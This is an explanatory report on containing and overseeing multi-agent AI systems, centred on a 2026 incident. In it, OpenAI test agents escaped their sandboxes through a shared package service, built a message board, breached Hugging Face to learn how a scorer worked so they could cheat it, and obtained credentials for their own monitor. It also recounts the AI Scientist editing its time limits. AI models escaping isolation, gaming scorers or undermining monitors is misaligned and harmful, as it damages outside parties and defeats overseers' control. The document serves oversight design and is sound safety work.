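OpenAI meant to isolate each agent from its host computer, from agents working on other tasks and from the internet. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from its own installation of JFrog's Artifactory, a package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, many agents used the same credential for this service. The service could also reach the internet to download packages, so it connected every agent to the others and to the outside world.

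| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message in the package service, asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic overloads the service, and staff discover the intrusion |
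| 7 July | Tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the message board and about 1,300 transcripts on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

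More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message. When the attack accelerated on 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. These counts are approximate because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, and it made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice.

A sandbox that almost always contains a single agent can still fail in a test of this size. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 20,000 agents working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If the agents can exchange messages, one success may give all of them a way out, so keeping them off the internet also involves isolating them from one another.

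### The harm to Hugging Face and others

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar test.

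Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company still had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the affected credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, so the incident created work for people whose data the agents had never touched.

The agents also used an account on an unnamed storage service and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud firm Modal. They gained administrator access to a research cluster within OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If the components being monitored can compromise their monitor, it may fail when the overseer needs it most. The tool did raise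 the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

### Why the early signs did not lead to containment

OpenAI had at least three chances to contain the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to the ExploitGym agents and found them using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

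The third chance came when the agents overloaded the service on 4 July. Staff investigating the outage found unauthorised administrator access. They took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the weakness the agents had used and notified JFrog. But the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Other people in the company had the evidence that the agents were working together.

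The repair removed one weakness but left all the sandboxes dependent on a service that could reach the internet, and within days the agents had found another flaw in that service. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board, but it did not change the model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that started the new board ran on a model trained while the earlier board and internet access existed. An overseer who resets a shared service but keeps the same model may see the same behaviour again.

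The outage on 4 July also complicates the case for quotas. A cap on each agent's traffic might have kept the package service running, but staff discovered the intrusion because of the outage. A quota is safer if it raises an alert whenever a component reaches its limit.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know of the breach until a week after it happened. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, when credentials its staff had recovered matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

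OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay favoured the monitors, since OpenAI had improved them with this incident in mind.

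### Isolation measures since July

OpenAI first blocked its research sandboxes from using the package service, then removed the service from that environment. It also cut off all outbound network traffic from the sandboxes for a time and moved the agents' code into virtual machines, which isolate it better from the host computer. High-risk work now has two independent layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster. Further controls are meant to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

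A second layer helps greatly if it fails independently of the first. In the example of 20,000 agents, if each layer fails one time in 10,000, adding the second reduces the probability that at least one agent gets out from 86% to about 0.02%. Most of this gain disappears if one configuration mistake can open both layers.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI reduced standing privileges (access that stays available when no task needs it) and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. This directly tests for connections that the network diagram doesn't show.

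The new barriers failed on 20 September, when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. In July, the agents had internet access for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. After the September failure, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

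IT之家 describes a central control that stops further model output from research work within 35 seconds of a command. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a research task has no shutdown mechanism of its own. The control is a circuit breaker for a whole group of components, and its value depends on how soon a person or an automated system triggers it.

### Misaligned models or lax security

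OpenAI attributes the incident to missing safeguards and misaligned models, meaning models that pursued aims their developers did not intend. It identifies four patterns: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

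Two observations support this explanation. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical but took part anyway, while others who saw the same messages refused. The agents also continued the attack after they had found a way to produce the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could disguise their cheating.

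Critics see a conventional security failure. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the sandboxes' security was "extremely lax" and that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, called the attack an example of negligence. Other specialists told the technology site TechCrunch much the same, according to Origo's Hungarian report *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026). One of them, Martin Boone, argued that an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet.

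The two explanations overlap more than their wording suggests. Misra says the agents communicated because training had rewarded it, and OpenAI's investigation found that training had reinforced unauthorised communication and probing of the surrounding systems. OpenAI calls this behaviour misalignment because nobody wanted it, while Misra says the training worked as expected. OpenAI also accepts that its safeguards were too weak.

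They differ more on the remedy. Boone's disconnected environment would have protected Hugging Face whatever the models were trying to do, but it would not have stopped the agents from exchanging messages through a package service inside that environment or from attacking OpenAI's own systems. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls concentrating on securing test environments a "losing battle" because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

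The September failure fits both accounts, because OpenAI had made a configuration mistake and a model searched for a way through. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

The critics have the stronger case on what would have prevented the July harm outside OpenAI. The agents used previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI did not need to know about those flaws to see that one service connected all the sandboxes to one another and to the internet. Most companies also have little choice of remedy. The manufacturer in the purchasing example cannot retrain its provider's model, but it can decide what its agents share.

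### What isolation costs

OpenAI's stricter isolation has delayed its work and increased its computing needs. Help Net Security reports that in August the company paused a type of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and left many other research tasks waiting for secure environments. The expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Isolation also limits what models can learn from. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* notes that OpenAI considers live internet access useful for teaching models to browse, but has stopped using it to train its most advanced models until safeguards improve.

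Ordinary companies face the same choice on a smaller scale, because an agent's usefulness depends largely on what it can access. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts and observes that the permissions that give agents more autonomy also expose their users to more risk. It recommends working out before deployment how one agent's failure could trigger failures in agents that depend on it. For the purchasing network, this would mean listing everything the buying agents share and deciding which of those things they need.

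The buying agents benefit from sharing the notes file. If each kept its own notes, a false note would mislead one agent instead of four. But each agent would have to find out for itself that a supplier is slow, so the company might have four late deliveries before all the agents knew. Quotas have a similar drawback to separate notes. With a cap of 15,000 tokens a minute, a buying agent with a large order has to wait even if the other components are idle and 85,000 tokens of the allowance are unused.

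The manufacturer could keep most of the benefit by letting all four agents read one approved notes file but having each write only to its own list of proposed notes. A member of the purchasing staff would check the proposals once a day against suppliers' emails and delivery records, then copy the correct ones into the approved file. The checks would take staff time, and a useful warning might reach the other agents a day late, but a false note could affect the other three agents only if the reviewer missed it.

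## Oversight and the power to stop

The staff member who checks the buying agents' proposed notes once a day oversees a small part of the purchasing network. Oversight means seeing what the components do, understanding it, and being able to intervene in time to prevent serious harm. Reid and colleagues define it similarly, and add that the people overseeing the agents should be operationally responsible for them.

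A log lets people see what happened, but they may not understand it soon enough to act. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, cites a test of Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour just to read them.

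Human approval can also add very little. A manager who has to click "approve" on every order but has no time to read the suppliers' emails is not checking anything. Passi and Singh call this nominal oversight. The agent products they observed usually offered ways to intervene, such as confirmation prompts, but much less help in understanding what the agent had done.

Even people who understand a problem may fail to correct it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search before someone ended it.

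### Evidence from a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh based their study on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and on interviews with people who build and use agents. The laboratory's team was testing whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do routine research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. The team examined the agents' outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching the agents as they worked.

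One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly's speed for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range. The team found the error only by looking at how the agent had reached its answer.

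In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher checked the data with a plot of the left and right legs, which should move alternately. The plot shows at a glance whether the data still resemble a walking fly, which a long log does not. But the plot can look right even if every label is off by one video frame, which can happen because Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one.

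Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need a few signals chosen for the task more than complete records. They also want organisations to decide beforehand who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or order a rerun. Their study describes a handful of cases from one laboratory, so it shows how oversight can fail but not how often. The scientists were also experts with time to investigate, so a busy purchasing department would probably catch fewer errors.

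### How many alerts people can check

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, and an automatic monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. The monitor would raise about 600 false alerts for every 60,000 actions, or every hour. If each alert takes five minutes to check, that is 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 50 reviewers. To cover every hour of the week, the company would need about 210 people working 40 hours each.

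Suppose also that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that the monitor catches 90% of those. It then flags 5.4 of the six harmful actions in an average hour, and the share of alerts that are real is

5.4 / (5.4 + 600) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer who checks 12 alerts an hour would find a real one about once every nine hours. The share is low because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. Catching every harmful action would raise the share only to 1%, while reducing false alerts makes a large difference:

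| Harmless actions flagged | False alerts an hour | Reviewers needed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 50 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 5.5 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 6 | 1 | 47% |

A modest shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. Forty reviewers can check 480 alerts an hour, but 605 arrive, so the backlog grows by 125 an hour. After eight hours, about 1,000 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits more than two hours.

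Reid and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers come to trust the agents too much and approve by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. They recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer. When alerts exceed it, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also suggest planting known faults among the alerts to see how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted faults, their true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%.

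### How a fault grows during the response

A fault may spread while its alert waits. If the number of affected agents doubles every *T* minutes, then after *t* minutes it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*T*)

If a fault doubles every ten minutes, it grows eightfold during a 30-minute response and 64-fold in an hour. A fault that began in one agent could reach hundreds of the 1,000 agents within 100 minutes, while its alert was still in the two-hour queue. Responding in 15 minutes instead of 30 would limit growth to 2.8-fold. The response time *t* includes detecting the fault, checking the alert and carrying out the stop.

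### Choosing what people check

An overseer can check a random sample of actions, whether or not they raised an alert. This works well for common faults. If 2% of orders contain a certain mistake, a sample of 150 orders has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If a harmful action occurs once in 10,000 actions, the overseer needs a sample of about 30,000 to have the same chance of catching one, which would take 2,500 hours to check at five minutes per action.

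Tiered alerts reserve people's time for the actions that matter most. Reid and colleagues would let automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send people the ones that are irreversible, unusual or likely to affect outsiders. If 5% of the 60,000 actions need human review, the monitor raises about 30 false alerts an hour among them, enough work for two or three reviewers. The tiers should reflect how far an action's effects can spread as well as its immediate harm. Adding a line to the shared notes file, for example, does little immediate harm and is easy to reverse, but it can affect many components.

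AI monitors can also screen alerts before they reach people. Suppose a second model dismisses 90% of the false alerts and 5% of the real ones. The company then needs five or six reviewers instead of 50, but the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer falls from 90% to 85.5%. The second model will dismiss more of the real alerts if it makes the same errors as the agents it monitors.

Some monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work by Anthropic, showing that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's aims. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI acknowledged this risk and said the company had designed its training to discourage models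 from hiding their intentions.

Reid and colleagues still consider written reasoning one of the best signs available, partly because models cannot solve some tasks without writing steps down. They recommend keeping monitors' scores out of training, because rewarding agents for good scores could teach them to evade the monitor.

### Patterns spread across many agents

A monitor that checks each agent separately can miss a change that shows only in the total. Suppose each of 1,000 agents calls a shared service an average of ten times an hour, and the monitor raises an alert if any agent makes 25 calls in an hour. If every agent's average rises to 11, hardly any will reach 25, but the hourly total will rise from about 10,000 to about 11,000. If the agents vary independently, the total normally stays within about 200 of its average, so a rise of 1,000 is easy to detect.

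The rise is harder to recognise if the agents usually get busy at the same time, for example on Monday mornings. The overseer then has to compare each total with similar hours in earlier weeks. The overseer also can't tell from a total which agents caused the change or why, so someone still has to examine individual logs.

Overseers can also count, for example, how many agents write to the same place or switch to the same supplier within an hour. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July 2026, agents passed messages to one another in the names of directories they created there. A single new directory would mean little. But agents were supposed to use the service only to fetch software, so a count of the agents creating directories would probably have stood out.

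When agents belong to different companies, each company can usually see only its own part of a pattern. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies with a shared framework combine their data to monitor all the agents together. They note that the infrastructure to do this in open environments does not yet exist.

### How many agents to supervise

A company can also reduce the load by running fewer agents. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, used a mathematical model from economics to work out how the best team size depends on the quality of monitoring. The paper contains no experiment. In the model, a designer chooses the number of agents, *n*, and rewards them according to a noisy measure of their joint output:

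*y* = *e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ + *ε*

Here *e*ᵢ is the effort, or resources, that agent *i* puts in, and *ε* is a random measurement error with variance *G*(*n*)*σ*². Ray assumes that *G* grows faster than in proportion to *n*, so doubling the team more than doubles the variance. The best team size then satisfies

*nG*′(*n*) − *G*(*n*) = 1/(*rcσ*²)

where *r* is the agents' aversion to uncertain rewards and *c* reflects the cost of their effort. Noisier measurement makes the right-hand side smaller, so the best team is smaller too.

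Ray then adds a supervising agent that can reduce the measurement error at a cost. A better supervisor makes a larger team worthwhile. For example, if *G* is proportional to *n*², halving the supervisor's cost of monitoring doubles the best team size. For a team of fixed size, a supervisor is worth having only when noise is moderate. With little noise, a fixed automatic measure is good enough, and with a lot, supervision costs more than it gains.

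These results depend on the assumption about *G*. If the errors in measuring different agents were independent, *G* would be proportional to *n*. The left-hand side of the equation would then always be zero, and adding another agent would always be worthwhile. If the errors have a correlation *ρ*, then *G*(*n*) = *n* + *ρn*(*n* − 1), and the best team size is 1/√(*ρrcσ*²). Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 halves the best team size. Ray's assumption is plausible when the monitors are language models, which often make the same mistakes.

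The model supports running fewer agents where their work is hard to check, but it doesn't give a number a company could use. It assumes that all agents respond to rewards, and its main results also assume that the agents are identical. It leaves out sudden faults, late responses and emergency stops.

### Four ways to stop a component

| Type of stop | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
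| Pause | Halts the agent's loop but keeps its context | Payments already sent still go through |
| Shutdown | Ends the running instance | The context is lost unless someone has saved it, and other software may start a new copy |
| Revoking credentials | Makes services reject the agent | Services that check access only once may keep accepting it |
| Cutting links | Blocks traffic to and from the agent | The block may also stop the overseer's commands and monitoring data |

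The best order of interventions depends on how fast the harm is growing. If the buying agents are making fraudulent purchases, the overseer should first cut their link to the payment tool, because this blocks payments through the tool whatever the agents do next. The overseer can then pause the agents, beginning with any that can start others, revoke their credentials and cut the remaining links. Shutdown should come last, after someone has saved the agents' contexts and logs, because it can destroy evidence. If one agent has misread an email, a pause is probably enough.

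Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the agents it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown command pass automatically to these sub-agents, and that each sub-agent have a time limit in case the command does not reach it. Limiting the number of sub-agents and the resources they use reduces the harm from any that keep running.

Revoking access can fail in a similar way. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. To prevent this, the agent or the payment system must check the limit again just before the purchase.

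An intruder that can create credentials can replace any that are revoked. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents obtained the signing key that the package service used to prove credentials were genuine, and they used it to forge administrator credentials. Revoking the forged credentials one at a time would not have been enough, because the agents could have made more until someone replaced the key.

### Keeping the stop independent

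An agent should not be able to change the mechanism that stops it. Passi and Singh recall that the AI Scientist, a research system Sakana AI introduced in 2024, sometimes exceeded the time limits on its experiments. It tried to edit the code to extend the limits instead of making the experiments faster. A limit enforced by a separate program, in files the agent cannot edit, would have prevented this.

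Stop commands must also not depend on the service that is failing. If the purchasing staff send them through the same network and login service that the agents use, an overload could delay the commands or prevent the staff from logging in. The staff need a separate login and a separate route to the payment tool, and should test both regularly.

Alternatively, the network can stop unless someone allows it to continue. For example, each buying agent could need a new permit every five minutes, and the payment tool could reject any order without a valid permit. If the overseer lost contact with the agents, spending would end within five minutes. But a fault in the permit service would stop every agent, much as expired leases kept Amazon from starting new virtual machines during its 2025 outage. This risk is reasonable when the work can wait, as it can when agents are buying air filters.

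### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Staff may hesitate to use even a reliable stop if they are unsure whether an alert is real. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI began requiring responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. OpenAI says it is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

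Fortune reports that OpenAI designed its monitors to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. In the long term, OpenAI aims for severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. Hugging Face has improved its alerts so that a severe one now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on its cost, the probability *p* that the alert is real and the harm that the pause would prevent:

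*p* × preventable harm > cost of the pause

If 1% of alerts are real, a €10,000 pause is worthwhile when it would prevent more than €1 million of harm from a real fault. The 30-minute rule therefore suits severe alerts, but applying it to every alert in the 1,000-agent example would be impractical. With a two-hour queue, every new alert would miss the deadline, and the company would have to pause nearly all its agents. The deadline may also tempt responders to call an alert false to avoid an expensive pause, so a second person should later check some of those decisions.

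### Whether emergency stops can work

Some legal scholars doubt that emergency stops are effective for agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that designers of a kill switch have to specify in advance which events will shut the system down, but agents often meet situations nobody foresaw. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action. They add that agents can act faster than people can follow, and that close oversight can remove much of the benefit of using agents.

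Gardhouse and colleagues direct this argument at the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let people halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it naive to assume that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time, or that halting the agent and reversing its actions is technically feasible.

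A trigger can still be useful for faults that its designers did not foresee. Under OpenAI's rule, a severe alert that nobody can explain is enough, and a cap on total spending works whatever causes the overspending. People can also stop an agent for a reason that nobody wrote down in advance. But some signal has to reach them, so a fault that does not affect anything the overseer measures can continue unnoticed.

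Designers can also delay irreversible actions to leave time to stop them. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before transactions become final. If the payment tool held every order for an hour, a stop within that hour would prevent the payment, but purchases would be slower. A delay is less useful when the action is urgent. It also cannot help if the agent acts through a channel without a delay, for example by emailing confidential prices to a supplier.

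The need for a safe state is harder to meet. If the purchasing network stops, staff can complete unfinished orders by phone. An agent that balances a power grid cannot simply stop, because supply and demand keep changing. Its designers have to provide a simpler controller that can take over immediately, and test the handover in advance.

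## Updates, testing and rollback

A handover that worked in last month's test may fail today if the agent, the backup controller or a service between them has since changed. Each test covers one configuration, the set of versions running at the time. An update creates a new configuration, so the overseer has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

### When an old test still counts

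A test result remains valid after an update that cannot affect what the test measured. Suppose the manufacturer has confirmed that its payment tool rejects every order above €5,000. Giving the buying agents a new model does not invalidate that result, because the tool applies the limit whatever the agents write. The result stops being valid only if someone changes the tool or gives an agent another way to pay.

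Results that depend on how a model behaves are much less durable. For example, the reviewing agent may have caught 90% of faulty orders in a test, but that rate was measured on the kinds of faults the old buying agents tended to make. New buying agents may make fewer but subtler mistakes, so the reviewer's catch rate can fall even though nobody has changed the reviewer.

Testing a new component on its own is not enough. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach it alone. For example, if one agent can add a supplier's bank details and another can approve orders, together they can send money to a stranger, which neither could do alone. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are safe on every input when run alone and unsafe only when the two match,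 like a key and a lock. The paper also gives a number of steps after which a system that has done nothing dangerous will stay safe, but this number grows exponentially with the number of agents. If it were 1,000 for one agent, it would be 10⁶⁰ for 20.

These proofs rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how often separately tested components fail together. A company has to test the assembled network to find out. Reid and colleagues recommend running the network for many rounds in realistic conditions, because some failures take time to build up and single-question tests would miss them.

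*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) examines how changes to the software around a model can combine in the same way. One update might let a buying agent read suppliers' web pages, and another might let it send email. Each update could pass its own tests, but with both in place, a malicious web page could cause the agent to email confidential prices to a competitor.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompt templates, the method of retrieving documents or a large part of the documents changes. The purchasing network's notes file changes too often for that, so the company would have to run the tests on a schedule instead.

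### Billions of configurations, 1,710 pairs

A network of 20 components with three live versions each has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible configurations. Testing them all at one per second would take 110 years. But fewer than 20 well-chosen configurations are enough to test every version of each component with every version of every other. The 20 components form 190 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of versions, which makes 1,710 combinations in total. Each configuration covers 190 of these, so a tester needs at least nine configurations.

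Testing pairs is enough when no failure needs more than two particular versions together. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that most failures in conventional software meet this condition, based on the US standards agency's studies from 1999 to 2004. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe, single values caused about 40% of the failures and combinations of two caused another 30%. Three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%, and none of the failures they had seen in any program needed more than six.

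Testing every pair of versions can miss a failure that requires three changes at once. Suppose a new router labels more requests as urgent, a new buying agent skips the price comparison for urgent requests, and a new reviewing agent accepts urgent orders without one. The company would overpay only if all three new versions were running, so every test that combined two of them with the old version of the third would pass. To cover all triples, the tester would have to check 30,780 combinations, using at least 27 configurations.

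Pair testing probably works less well for AI networks than NIST's figures indicate. A conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input, but a language model's output can vary, so it may need many runs in every configuration. If the network has a shared memory, its behavior also depends on past configurations, because the current version may read notes written by a version that the company replaced last month.

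A company can avoid most combinations of old and new versions by finishing each component's update before starting the next. Upgrading all 20 components this way takes the network through only 21 configurations, while independent updates could take it through any of 1,048,576.

### Why small regressions escape notice

A regression is a loss of quality after a change. To detect one in an agent whose results vary from run to run, a tester has to compare success rates over many trials. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adapts a standard formula for the number of trials that each version needs:

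*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates of the old and new versions. The usual thresholds are a 5% total risk of a false alarm across both directions, which makes *z*_α 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which makes *z*_β 0.84. Detecting a drop from 80% to 77% then takes about 2,900 trials of each version. With 100 trials each, the tester would have only about a 7% chance of detecting it. A drop from 80% to 70% takes about 290 trials of each version to detect.

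Bhardwaj puts the price of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 2,900 runs of each version would cost $29,000 to $87,000. Simple tasks cost far less. The 7,605 trials in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. Testers can save money by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is clear, which cut the number of trials in those experiments by 78%.

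Some test results should count as inconclusive rather than as a pass or a failure. An agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials has a measured success rate of 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. If the company requires 85%, Bhardwaj would call the result inconclusive and run more trials.

Averages can also hide a serious regression. Suppose the manufacturer tests 950 routine orders and 50 that involve advance payment. A new version raises the success rate on the routine orders from 80% to 82% but lowers it on the advance-payment orders from 90% to 60%. The overall rate still rises, from 80.5% to 80.9%. *CASPER* (2026) therefore groups related test cases into slices and looks for a regression in each one.

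*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes something similar for companies that rent their models. The company writes down measurable requirements, tests each category of risk separately and holds back an update if any category falls short. In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, database and authentication code stayed fairly stable from one model to another, but tasks that required a fixed output format often broke. One model wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, which a person could easily ignore but which might make a payment tool reject the order.

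### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives their dates and effects:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Fix released from 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
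| A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| New code for choosing the next token triggered a compiler fault | 26 August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared, confirmed in Haiku 3.5 | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

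A fault that affects so few requests is almost impossible to find with an average score. Suppose misrouted requests succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%. If they made up 0.8% of traffic, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and a tester would need nearly a million trials of each version to detect the drop. If they made up 16%, the rate would fall by 3.2 points, and the tester would need about 2,600 trials of each version.

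The compiler fault was older, but a temporary patch from December 2024 had accidentally hidden it. Engineers removed the patch in August because they believed their new code had solved the original problem. The fault then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

User complaints began in early August, but at first they looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Releasing changes to a small group first did not expose them either. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports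 did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked the increase to an ordinary load-balancing change.

### Product changes in the spring of 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. This time, Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the software around the models, none of which altered a model's weights (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

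On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that the change would reduce quality slightly and increase speed a lot. Users preferred the higher quality, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program should have cleared Claude's old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices. This probably also made users reach their usage limits faster. Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April.

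The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

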